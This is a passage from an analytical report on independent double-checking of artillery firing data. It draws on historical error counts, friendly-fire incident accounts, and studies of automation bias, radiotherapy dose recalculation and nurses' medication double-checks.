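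Checking matters because nobody can correct a mistake after the gun fires. Haste also weakens existing checks, as it did among the crews on Salisbury Plain who wanted to be first. Errors also cause delays. In one case from Leinberger's thesis, a communications failure led a unit to process the same fire mission twice, and the unit had to stop firing until an investigation was over. That stoppage probably took more time than a great many ten-second checks.

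Nobody in these sources has counted how many soldiers died because shells came ten seconds late, or how many errors came from hurrying. The invented error rates from earlier can still illustrate the trade-off. In that example, a check prevented about 66 errors in 100,000 missions, or about one per 1,500 missions. If the check adds 10 seconds to each mission, preventing one error means about four hours of waiting, spread over 1,500 missions. If it adds 50 seconds, the total is about 21 hours.

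Delaying 1,500 requests by ten seconds each, about four hours in total, seems worthwhile if it keeps one shell from landing on the wrong people. Most of those requests will not come from troops in desperate trouble, though many of the prevented errors would only have sent shells into empty ground. A total delay of twenty-one hours is harder to justify in combat. On a training range, where nobody is waiting to be rescued, even the slower arrangement does little except make people wait longer.

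The hardest case is a request for fire from troops who are very close to the enemy. A delay is most dangerous for them, but a small error could also land shells on them. The 1996 SOP's standard of "maximum speed consistent with safety" doesn't help much here because speed and safety conflict. It is better to do as much of the check as possible before the request comes, and the rest while the crew is laying the gun.

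### Matching the check to the mission

A center doesn't have to check everything equally. Fire direction officers already spend less time analyzing a target when the request is urgent, and they can do the same with checks.

| Mission | Check before firing |
|---|---|
| Planned target | Full check in advance, repeated when the guns move or the weather data change |
| First rounds at a new target | Full check while the crew lays the gun |
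| Any target near friendly troops or civilians | Full check on every set of data, including corrections |
| Small correction elsewhere | Safety limits, and a look at whether the settings changed by about the right amount |
| Immediate suppression, with no friendly troops or civilians near the target | Safety limits and a look at the map, with the full check finished while the first shells are in the air |

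The check adds the least delay when targets are planned. If a company expects an attack along a particular road, the center can work out both solutions hours ahead and investigate any difference without time pressure. When the request comes, the center only has to confirm that nothing has changed.

The U.S. Marine Corps training standard for "danger close" missions covers targets within 600 meters of a friendly position. The observer has to say "danger close" in the request, so the center knows before it starts computing that the mission needs a full check. These standards include no such announcement for civilians, so someone has to look for houses on the map.

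The light check for corrections takes a few seconds. If the observer is looking in roughly the same direction as the gun is pointing and asks for a shift of 100 meters to the right at a range of 10 kilometers, the deflection should change by about 10 mils. A change of 100 mils indicates a mistake. But this test compares each set of data only with the one before it. An error in the first set carries over into all the others, so the first set needs the full check. The unit should also return to a full check once the corrections add up to a fixed distance.

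If the center doesn't finish the full check until the first shells are in flight, it can still order check firing before the guns shoot again. An error that would have affected thirty shells then affects only the first few.

In a graded scheme, an officer under pressure can call almost any mission urgent, and within a few weeks the lightest check may become the normal one without anyone noticing. The unit should write down which missions qualify for each level of check and record the level each mission received. If the share of missions given only the lightest check rises from 5% to 50%, the commander should find out whether the fighting has changed or officers have become too quick to choose that check.

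### Testing the checkers with planted errors

A unit that commits staff and time to a check should know how well it catches errors. Real errors are too rare to test this, so an instructor has to plant some, as with the extra bags at the gun. In an exercise without live ammunition, he can have the computer operator enter a target with two digits swapped and see whether the check stops the mission.

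Many units could plant errors in training they already conduct, such as in three or four of the U.S. Army's 18 dry missions for fire direction centers. The rest should be clean so that the crew doesn't come to expect an error. Mortar units could do the same when their commanders certify their fire direction centers under the Army's *FM 3-22.91* (2008). That manual recommends that gunners pass an examination every six months, which would be a reasonable interval here too.

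An error that the instructor puts only in the main computer tests whether the checker is paying attention, while an error in a source both operators use, such as a sheet with the wrong position for a gun, tests whether the check is independent. If the two solutions agree and nobody notices the shared error, the checker may have done everything right, and the unit needs to change its procedure instead of retraining him.

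With a tolerance of ±4.5 mils, a 4-mil error will usually pass even if everyone does the job perfectly, so an instructor who wants to test people should plant errors well outside the tolerance. Smaller errors are useful for testing the tolerance, but the unit should count them separately.

When the center notices a difference, it has to hold the mission, resist reworking only the chart, and find the cause. The Marine Corps already trains officers in a similar task, which they are meant to practice every month. When the officer hears that shells have landed in the wrong place, he works out the size of the error and whether it affects one gun or the whole battery. He then looks for the source in the computer's database and at the guns, and confirms that the suspected mistake would produce an error of that size in that direction. He also has to make sure that there are no other errors, a step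 that is easy to forget after finding the first. A planted-error test can use the same steps before anyone fires.

For every planted error, the unit should record:

- what the error was, how large it was and where the instructor put it
- who was checking, and how many hours into the shift
- whether the checker had seen the computer's answer first
- whether the center held the mission, and how many seconds that took
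- whether it found the true cause

It should also record how long the check took on the clean missions and how many of them it stopped by mistake. Otherwise a checker could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The timings will show which row of the delay table applies to the unit.

To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of planted errors, a center would have to catch about 60 in a row. At five planted errors a month, that takes a year. The people will have changed by then, so the result reflects the unit's procedure and training more than any one checker. Marine centers keep their daily journals for only 30 days unless the commander sets a different period, so the test results need a separate file.

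Commanders should be careful about punishing people for missing an error. If a bad score can hurt someone's career, crews will warn one another which missions are tests, and scores will rise even if the checking gets no better.

The instructor also has to remove the errors from the database after the exercise. If he leaves a wrong offset there, the next crew may use it with live ammunition. He should keep a numbered list of everything he changed and restore each item himself. A second person should then compare the database with a clean copy before the unit fires again.

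## What the record of artillery errors and accidents shows

A unit can plant errors to learn how well its own people catch mistakes. For artillery in general, the nearest equivalent is a set of counts from 1944, when US Army researchers watched gun crews and recorded what went wrong. Most later evidence comes from accidents, which are far rarer than errors and don't include errors that somebody caught in time.

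### The errors that observers counted in 1944

During the Second World War, the US Army had to train artillery soldiers quickly, and they made mistakes that long peacetime practice had largely eliminated. The Armored Medical Research Laboratory's *Study of Errors in Field Artillery Practice* (1944) was a first attempt to find out where these mistakes arose. The laboratory's researchers, based at Fort Knox, Kentucky, observed training at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and added counts from the Field Artillery School. Crews then used paper charts, spoken commands and sights with engraved scales.

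| Activity | Amount of work | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| School troops at Fort Sill, errors at the battery | 95 practice missions | 56 |
| Battery from a well-trained battalion at Fort Bragg | 16 practice missions, 231 rounds | 15 |
| Messages and spoken commands | Average mission | 3 |
| Work in the fire direction center | Average mission | About 1 |
| Experienced soldiers reading a gun sight | 340 readings | 21 |
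| Inexperienced soldiers reading the same sight | 400 readings | 90 |
| Student officers measuring angles for surveying | 655 readings | 102 |

The figure for message errors matters most to someone designing a check, because the school also counted how many of them people caught. They corrected two of the three before firing, which left about one per mission. The delay from these corrections made the battalion's fire on the target less concentrated. The laboratory didn't explain how people found the errors or how many of the fire direction center's own errors they caught.

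Many errors at the guns were large. Of the school troops' 24 wrong deflections, 17 were off by 100 mils or more, which is roughly 500 meters at a range of 5 kilometers. Only one was off by less than 10 mils. Crews also fired the wrong charge four times in the 95 missions, and the same mistake occurred on Salisbury Plain 70 years later.

A small error can waste more ammunition than a large one, because the observer correcting the fire assumes that the guns moved exactly as ordered and bases the next correction on that. The observer will usually notice a shell that lands half a kilometer away, although it may already have endangered friendly troops.

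The 100-mil error occurred because the gun sight and the surveying instrument both showed the hundreds on one scale and the last two digits on another. At 795 mils, the pointer on the first scale almost touches the 8, so a hurried reader takes the 8, adds the 95 and gets 895. Nine of 110 student officers made this mistake. On the gun sight, the worst angle was 1,011 mils, which six of 17 experienced soldiers misread by 100 mils.

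This matters for checking because a second reader tends to misread the same angles as the first. As a rough estimate from the laboratory's figures, if two of the 17 experienced soldiers, picked at random, had read every angle, both would have been 100 mils off about 0.7% of the time. If the mistakes had been spread evenly across all 20 angles, the figure would have been about 0.2%. The researchers deliberately chose many awkward angles, so neither percentage applies to ordinary firing. But the threefold difference and the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's programs both arose because some cases are hard for everyone.

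A check can even create an error. In one mission, a gun received an order to shift left 110, then right 10, for a total of left 100. A gunner asked for a check and got the reply "Command was L 100." He thought this was a new command replacing the right 10, so he added it to the left 110 and ended up at left 210. The reply was accurate but didn't specify whether it was a total or another shift. Someone answering a query should give the complete setting that the gun ought to show, so the gunner can compare it with his scale.

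The laboratory noticed that errors in well-trained units often followed a confused or changed command, so they weren't spread evenly over the day. More training made errors less frequent but did little to change where they occurred. A center that can't check everything fully could do a full check whenever a command changes.

These observations were preliminary, and the counts aren't strictly comparable. The well-trained battery made almost one error per mission and the school troops only 0.6, probably because the observers at Fort Bragg counted more kinds of mistake. Of 1,765 errors counted over two years at Fort Sill, about 80% occurred at the guns and the rest came from the officer in charge of the gun position. That count doesn't include the number of missions, so it gives no error rate. The Armored Medical Research Laboratory planned to record every step of live firing next, and any later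 results should be in its *Final report on Project*.

The 1944 error rates don't apply to a modern fire direction center, because a digital display has no second scale to misread and a computer doesn't make arithmetic slips. But people still make other mistakes. One operator using a computer entered 11.2 mils instead of 1.2. Eight student officers recorded 853 for an angle of 836, apparently because they read 835 and swapped the last two digits, and a soldier at a keyboard can do the same.

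### Inaccuracy without mistakes

Even when nobody makes a mistake, shells can miss because of old weather data, worn barrels or poor maps. British gunners called such inaccuracy "error" and distinguished it from "mistakes," such as loading the wrong charge. In September 1945, a British committee reported on the accuracy of predicted fire, using evidence that included Canadian work. In predicted fire, the guns fire for effect on calculated data without an observer first correcting their aim.

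The inquiry was held because perhaps only 7% of predicted engagements had been accurate enough, according to British Artillery in World War 2's *Errors and Mistakes*. The committee drew on reports from operational research teams with the armies in Italy and northwest Europe, and on trials in Britain and Canada.

Weather corrections were the largest source of inaccuracy, mainly because gunners could be using measurements taken several hours earlier, before the wind changed. Errors in locating targets were the second largest. Gunners often took a target's height from a map, and in France a map could misplace a road junction by up to 100 meters, which led them to read the height of the wrong spot. In some trials, forward observers had a probable error of more than 100 yards in locating targets, even with good maps. Barrel wear and differences between batches of propellant also reduced accuracy.

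*British Artillery in World War 2* points out that errors in target location, weather data and the shared survey grid affect all the guns in much the same way, so their shells tend to miss on the same side of the target. Adding more guns doesn't cancel the error. Recomputing the firing data from the same weather message and map would expose almost none of these errors.

The 7% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people blundered. Over the next half century, the British Army made its fire much more accurate, mostly by getting better input data from sources such as weather balloons with instruments and a small radar on each gun that measured the speed of every shell. From 1970, computers made the calculations more precise and consistent.

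A 25-pounder gun had a crew of six, and the official minimum for firing it was four. In wartime, crews in the field often worked with three so that the other three could rest. The commander of the gun then loaded it himself. Officially, the drill still included a double check, but the commander now filled both roles in it, so nobody else was responsible for checking the charge he had prepared.

### An objection that was right and did not stop the guns

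During the Vietnam War, the US Army circulated reports of artillery incidents to warn other units. The headings in The Mighty Ninth's *Artillery Incident Reports* include wrong charges, serious miscommunication, confusion between steep and flat paths, mixed-up target numbers and problems with political clearance to fire. A second computation would mainly catch the confusion between steep and flat paths.

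The Department of the Army's *Special Operational Report* (1968) describes a 23-minute incident without naming the units involved. A US battery was firing at places the enemy might be using. Its fire direction center had computed charge 4, but the double check and read-back failed, and the battery fired charge 7. The shells landed in a US base camp, killing one soldier and wounding 37.

The camp's commander assumed that the enemy was attacking and ordered an alert. A division that the report calls "X" began firing at spots where enemy mortars might be. Then a radar operator in the camp detected mortar fire from outside and reported incoming rounds. An observer in a tower saw six to eight flashes in the same direction. The mortars belonged to a neighboring US division, and their shells were landing outside the camp. "X" Division didn't know about them because its neighbor had not reported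 the positions of all its firing units.

"X" Division asked its neighbor for permission to fire on the mortars, and the neighbor refused. As the radar operator kept reporting incoming rounds, "X" Division warned that it would authorize fire if the mortars didn't stop. It then ordered its batteries to aim at them. The batteries objected because the target was in a no-fire zone. Two minutes later, the division's artillery commander decided to fire anyway. The 34 shells landed in and around a friendly installation, killing 12 people and wounding 40.

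Nothing suggests that anybody miscalculated the firing data for those 34 shells. The neighbor's refusal and the batteries' objection were both correct, and either would have prevented the deaths if the commander had accepted it.

The commander had reasons not to wait. The division's plan allowed it to fire without clearance once a mortar attack had begun, and in a real attack, people in the camp could have died while he waited. He also had two separate reports that agreed, one from the radar and one from the observer in the tower. But the radar and the observer could only establish where the mortars were, and he needed to know whose they were. The craters in the camp were better evidence of who had started the shooting. The first crater report indicated that the fire had come from the direction of a US artillery unit, and soldiers later found fragments and fuzes with US markings. It is unclear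 whether the commander had heard about the craters when he gave the order.

The Department of the Army concluded that units had to keep stressing double checks and read-backs, that neighboring headquarters needed consistent rules, and that only high levels of command should permit exceptions. The last measure would probably have done little here, since a senior commander made the decision. It might have helped more to require an answer to the objection before anyone could overrule it. The batteries had in effect asked what was in the no-fire zone, and the neighboring division could probably have told them that its own mortars were there. That answer would have been much harder to override than a simple refusal. The account gives no reason for the division's refusal.

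Sometimes it is less clear afterward that overruling an objection was wrong. In a recollection that accompanies the incident reports in The Mighty Ninth, Doug Johnson, then a brigade liaison officer, says he gave a battery permission to fire "over some objections," relying heavily on a radar fix on the enemy's mortars. Some of the shells landed in a refugee camp and caused civilian casualties, but the incoming mortar fire stopped immediately. The radar fix may well have been right, but there was still good reason to object.

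### Two shells at Fort Drum

The two shells that fell about 1.5 miles short at Fort Drum exploded near a mess tent at 7:20 a.m. on March 20, 2002, according to the Associated Press' *Training accident kills one soldier, injures 14 others* (2002). One of the injured died that night, bringing the toll to two dead and 13 wounded.

Nine months later, the U.S. Army Safety Center's monthly safety bulletin, *Countermeasure*, published an explanation. It doesn't name Fort Drum, but the type of gun, the short fall and the numbers of dead and wounded all match. The unit was on a calibration mission, which normally measures how fast a gun's shells leave the barrel, and didn't follow the established firing procedures. The Center attributed the inadequate planning to fatigue and inexperience, and also blamed weak supervision and a shortage of soldiers qualified in the necessary specialties.

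That shortage may have been part of a wider one. In a late 2002 assessment published by the U.S. Army Field Artillery School (2002), its commandant, Major General Michael Maples, wrote that shortfalls in a newly merged fire direction specialty were still hurting artillery units. He wasn't discussing the accident, and the safety bulletin doesn't specify which specialties the unit lacked.

The bulletin doesn't state which setting was wrong, or whether the mistake was in the firing data or at the gun. It also doesn't state which procedures the unit broke, so readers can't tell whether those procedures included an independent check, or whether anybody made one.

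The soldiers in the tent were about 200 yards from the edge of the 90-square-mile target area, according to the Associated Press' *Army Training Accident Kills Soldier*. If the shells landed outside the permitted area because the firing data were wrong, comparing the data with correct safety limits should have stopped the mission, but that comparison wouldn't have caught a mistake made at the gun.

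The 1.5-mile miss (about 2,600 yards) ended only about 200 yards outside the target area, so an error a few hundred yards smaller would have stayed within the limits. Because this was a calibration mission and no troops under fire were waiting for support, a full second computation beforehand would not have caused a harmful delay.

### What the accident record leaves out

The accidents in this and earlier sections have something in common.

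| Accident | What went wrong | Would a second computation have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| US base camp, Vietnam War | Battery fired charge 7 instead of 4 | No |
| Friendly installation, same day | Commander took friendly mortars for enemy ones | No |
| Fort Sill, 1989 | Crew fired an overcharged round | No |
| Fort Drum, 2002 | Unit broke firing procedures | Unclear |
| Afghanistan, 2011 | Mortar round was faulty | No |
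| Fort Bragg, 2014 | Crew rammed a round in before the previous one had left the barrel | No |
| Salisbury Plain, 2014 | Crew fired charge 4 instead of 1 | No |
| Camp Pendleton, 2025 | Fuze malfunctioned | No |

Military Times' *Officers, crew disciplined in fatal Fort Bragg blast* (2015) reported that the Fort Bragg accident killed one soldier and injured seven. In Afghanistan, a mortar round landed on a tent and killed Sergeant Nathan Wyrick. *Sergeant was Killed by Friendly Fire* reported that Army investigators found the mortar crew had followed the right procedures and had the right calculations.

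The table doesn't show whether second computations are useful. If they work, the errors they catch don't become accidents, and the accidents that remain will mostly have other causes. The table would look the same if computing errors were so rare that nobody needed to check for them. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to count the errors that checkers caught. The eight cases also aren't a random sample, since each drew an investigation or a news story.

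Which errors draw attention depends a lot on luck. The Fort Sill shell landed 10 to 15 feet behind a formation of soldiers. Deseret News' *Errant shell kills 3 soldiers, hurts 23 in Oklahoma* quoted Lt. Col. John Dobbs as saying that the rifle range would have been empty 10 or 15 minutes later. The same mistake by the crew might then have left only a crater and a local report. On Salisbury Plain, people outside the battery might never have known about the shell if a farmer hadn't been close enough to hear it.

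Until recently, at least some armed forces made little effort to bring such reports together. Jeff Gibbs, who took charge of support for one of the US Marine Corps' howitzers in October 2001, found "no centralized method to look at artillery accidents" (Walton, 2002, *Risk management identifies problems, offers solutions in artillery field*). Units fixed problems locally, and the rest of the Corps didn't learn from them. After two accidents within eight days in February 2002, Gibbs brought together mechanics, gunners and engineers, who recommended changes to the manuals and a bar to stop the gun from collapsing during maintenance.

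Records can also give the wrong cause. The Army first attributed Wyrick's death to "combat related injuries," and the faulty round became public only after a newspaper's freedom of information request. Artillery is sometimes blamed wrongly, too. British Artillery in World War 2 suggests that many wartime complaints of shells falling short arose because the infantry had advanced too far or misreported their own position.

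Official accident counts are too broad to measure artillery errors. The U.S. Army Safety Center recorded 37 explosives accidents in its three most serious classes in fiscal year 2002, compared with 34 the year before. Accidents in the most serious class rose from one to five, and deaths rose from four to ten. These figures cover explosives of every kind, and the Center's bulletin doesn't give the number of rounds fired. The rise from one to five is also weak evidence that the risk had changed. If the risk was the same in both years, six independent accidents would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

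The January 2003 issue of the U.S. Army Safety Center's *Countermeasure* counted 15 incidents in the 1991 Gulf War in which US forces hit their own side. Twelve involved direct fire, where the shooter aims at a visible target. Two came from aircraft, and one came from indirect fire, which includes artillery. Artillery may have been safer than tanks, or it may have fired less often near friendly troops. The count alone doesn't show which, because it leaves out how many rounds each fired and how close they were to other units.

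Comparing accident counts without knowing how many rounds were fired can make the safer range look more dangerous. Suppose that over ten years one range had three accidents in 600,000 rounds and another had one in 50,000 (invented figures). The first had one accident per 200,000 rounds, so the second range's accident rate was four times as high even though it had fewer accidents.

### Whether checking reduces accidents

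The 1944 counts show that people corrected two out of three communication errors before the guns fired. Some of those errors would otherwise have put shells in the wrong place, so checking probably prevented some accidents. But none of these records compares accident rates between units that checked and similar units that didn't, so they can't show how many accidents checking prevents, or whether a second computation adds much to a read-back and a visual check of the propellant.

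A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the benefit of a new check. Armies tend to add checks after an accident, as the British did in 2014, and serious accidents are so rare that the next few years will usually pass without one whatever the army does. Comparing units at one moment could understate the benefit. If commanders order the most checking where the firing is most dangerous, the units that check most may also have the most accidents.

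Testing a new check by counting accidents would also take a very large number of rounds. Suppose that serious accidents happen once in 500,000 rounds (again an invented figure) and a unit introduces a new check. If the unit then fires 500,000 rounds without an accident, that proves very little, because there was a 37% chance of the same result without the check. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would take about 1.5 million rounds without an accident. A battery that fires 3,000 rounds a year would need 500 years to fire that many.

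Errors are common enough to study. If observers find wrong settings in 30 of 600 practice missions before a change in procedure and in 15 of 600 afterward, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Observers need to count both the errors the check catches and those it misses, because a rising number of catches alone could mean either better checking or more mistakes.

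## What experiments on double-checking show

Most controlled evidence on double-checking comes from outside artillery. Psychologists have tested people who monitor automated systems. Hospital researchers have studied recalculating radiotherapy plans and having a second nurse check medicine doses, both of which resemble checks in an artillery battery. These researchers could plant errors or count large numbers of real ones, so their results are more reliable than anything in the accident record. It is less clear how much the results apply to soldiers checking firing data with a chart.

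### Two people watching one machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence that it is wrong, or despite such evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine although other information contradicts it.

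Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge reached its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

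Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so they weren't especially trusting. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

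*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person would help. The NASA report gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and copilot. Both members had to watch for events, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The copilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two students had each missed 1.85 events independently, the pair would have missed only about 0.6. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but could easily have missed a small one.

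Skitka also compared kinds of training. Students who learned only that they could check the aid against the gauges followed 3.84 wrong instructions on average. Students who were ordered to check every instruction followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59, about a third fewer than those with the basic training. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect, and none of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

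The copilot saw the same screen and instructions as the pilot, like a section chief looking over an operator's shoulder. A soldier who plots the target from the original message, by contrast, produces his own figure, and comparing two written figures is easier than noticing that a gauge contradicts an instruction.

The result still suggests that d, the chance that a checker notices a disagreement, may be lower than the 95% assumed in the earlier example of error rates. The students followed all but 46% of the wrong instructions. If a checker did no better than that, the check in the example would remove about a third of the errors instead of two-thirds.

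Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of aircraft with electronic displays similar opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only when they looked through the results afterward, and it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected information that was never there. A soldier who sincerely says he looked at a setting may therefore be mistaken.

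Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that automation bias affects experts and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This fits Skitka's result that even the best-prepared students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention, as they do in a fire direction center running two missions.

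### When each checker relies on the other

Adding a second checker can also help less than expected because both people put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied this effect in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They gave participants three tasks modeled on work in a chemical plant's control room. One task was to monitor and cross-check a highly reliable automated process, either with sole responsibility or sharing it with another person.

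*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a related experiment in which some participants monitored a process alone and others were told that a crewmate would be monitoring it too. Those with a crewmate cross-checked the process significantly less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. A third group also had a crewmate but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it back. This group cross-checked more than those who had a crewmate but expected no feedback.

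*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments. Participants who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, teams did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, those in teams monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams did better than one person.

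Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of failures. Two people who each still find 80%, and whose misses are independent, will together find 96%. If each finds a quarter fewer, or 60%, they will together find 84%, only 4 percentage points more than one person working alone. If they also tend to miss the same failures, even that gain can disappear.

This is better evidence than the British inquiry had for its worry that extra layers of checking make each checker less careful. The settings differed, though, because Cymek's partners monitored the same process in parallel, while the people who checked propellant on Salisbury Plain did so one after another. A checker might well relax even more after earlier approvals than when working alongside a partner they couldn't see.

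The remedy is also harder to apply at a gun. Researchers know which failures they planted, so they can tell each participant how many he or she found. A battery seldom learns that a checker missed an error unless a shell lands in the wrong place. Instructors could provide this feedback by planting errors in tests, as long as they score each checker as well as the team.

### Recalculating a radiotherapy plan

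In radiotherapy, a planning computer works out how a machine should irradiate a tumor while sparing the tissue around it. The plan includes a number of monitor units, which measure the machine's radiation output. A second program then recalculates the dose or the monitor units from the same plan, and the staff compare the two results. If the results differ by more than the tolerance, someone has to find out why before the patient is treated.

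The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) publishes guidance on independent checks of calculated radiotherapy doses. Its Task Group 114 covered treatment plans with relatively simple beams. *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues) covers intensity-modulated radiotherapy, in which the strength of the radiation varies across each beam. It includes a 2012 survey of the tolerances hospitals were using.

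For intensity-modulated treatment, 51% of respondents accepted a difference of up to 5%. For a newer form in which the machine moves around the patient, 30% used 5%, while 34% had no specified limit. A hospital without a limit has to decide what is acceptable after seeing the difference, like a fire direction officer who hasn't set a tolerance beforehand. More than half of the users compared the dose at a single point, and only 6% compared it throughout the treated volume. Two plans can agree at one point and differ elsewhere, just as two sets of firing data can have the same deflection but different elevations. The task group warned that practice had changed since 2012, so these figures describe what hospitals did then and aren't recommended tolerances.

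Researchers can measure how many faulty plans a check catches only if they know which plans were faulty. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), an American quality assurance body, tests hospitals that want to take part in clinical trials. Each hospital plans a treatment for a phantom, a model of a patient's head and neck, and irradiates it. IROC then determines whether the phantom received the right dose. The hospitals also submit the results of their own checks, for which they measured the machine's output before treatment.

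*Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* compared institutions' own measurements of radiotherapy plans with IROC's results for 855 irradiations between 2003 and 2013. Under one interpretation of the institutions' measurements, they caught only 2% of the unacceptable plans.

Kry and colleagues (2019), in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement*, then tested recalculation on 339 phantom results. At the thresholds hospitals commonly used, it was 12 times as likely as the hospitals' measurements to detect a failing result. In a nearly identical set of 337 results that the team had presented a year earlier, 18 had failed. The measurements flagged one of these and the recalculation flagged 13. With only 18 failures, the recalculation's true detection rate could be from about 47% to 90%, but the gap between one and 13 is too large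 for chance to explain.

IROC recalculated with its own reference models of the treatment machines instead of each hospital's model. This probably explains part of the success, because a wrong value in a hospital's model couldn't affect both answers. A hospital that copied its machine data into the second program would lose that protection, as would a fire direction center that copied its stored data.

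Recalculation cannot show that a machine failed to deliver what the plan called for, which may explain some of the five failures it missed. It also raised more false alarms than the measurements did. Neither method was good at finding modest errors, which can fall within a wide tolerance.

Despite these limits, this is the best evidence for a second computation. It comes from real hospital plans, the researchers had a separate measurement of the true values, and another check that seemed plausible had missed nearly all the errors.

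### Double-checking medicines

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues studied 298 nurses in a children's hospital. Observers watched the nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer then compared the doses with the patients' records to identify errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked each dose.

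Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. For 92.5% of these, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, which the researchers call a primed check. For example, a nurse might say, "this should be 5 milliliters, shouldn't it?" Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check, and the other 231 received an incomplete check or none.

Where the rules required double-checking, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without, a difference well within the range of chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds to a 21% increase. This is a fair test of the rule as nurses actually followed it, but it provides almost no evidence about independent checking, because only 36 doses (1%) were checked independently. That low figure matters to a commander who orders an "independent check", because the nurses nearly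 always did some sort of double-check but almost never an independent one.

Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses. People who ask for a second opinion may pay more attention to the answer than people who are following a rule. But because nurses chose which doses to check, those doses, or the nurses who gave them, may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

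Double-checking had no demonstrable benefit and took an average of 6.4 minutes per dose, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

In 2019, Australian researchers published a systematic review of 13 studies and rated only three as good. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors, and none of the studies had measured harm to patients. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but argued that hospitals should keep independent checks and use them judiciously. That seems right, because the review found a lack of good evidence rather than evidence that independent checks fail.

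The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses in three wards for elderly patients. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without, so double-checking prevented roughly one error per 1,200 doses. The trial relied partly on staff reporting their own mistakes, so the true error rates were probably higher. If each check had taken 6.4 minutes, as in Westbrook and colleagues, preventing one recorded error would have taken over 120 hours of checking. Most of those errors would have been minor, since the trial covered only ordinary pills, inhalers and creams.

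In a smaller trial by Douglass and colleagues in 2018, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, and the researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Some pairs were giving insulin, which hospital policy required them to double-check, and the others were giving a sedative that needed only a single check. All the nurses in the double-check group found the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%.

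These numbers support double-checking, though the trial was small and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Independent checks in the trial also caught both errors more often than primed ones did. Still, two-thirds of the nurses who double-checked missed the wrong dose, which is discouraging because checking firing data is more like checking a dose than checking a drug. Someone can spot the wrong drug by reading a label, but spotting a wrong dose usually requires recalculating it.

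People sometimes skip most of a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% did any of the others. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, lists reasons nurses leave out checks, including interruptions, high workloads, crowded surroundings, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. It also warns that a completed record doesn't prove that anyone checked with care. The British gun crew that recited its charge check over closed cartridges similarly went through a check without doing it properly.

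Comparing hospitals with different rules doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces errors. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, covered double-checks during drug preparation. Units that checked only high-risk drugs were much more likely to report frequent errors than units that checked everything, but units that checked nothing were not reliably more likely to do so. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how willing they were to report errors.

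### How far these results apply to artillery

Anyone who applies these results to a fire direction center assumes that its work, time pressure, error frequency and training are similar enough to those in the experiments. This assumption holds better for some studies than for others.

| | Monitoring experiments | Radiotherapy recalculation | Medicine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest artillery task | Supervising a computer operator | Computing firing data a second time | Looking at a prepared charge |
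| Time pressure | Seconds to respond | Staff check before treatment | Several minutes per check |
| Frequency of errors | 12 planted in 100 events (Skitka) | 18 failures in 337 phantom tests | 2 to 3 recorded per 1,000 doses in the largest trial |
| People | Mostly students, some pilots | Hospital radiotherapy staff | Nurses |

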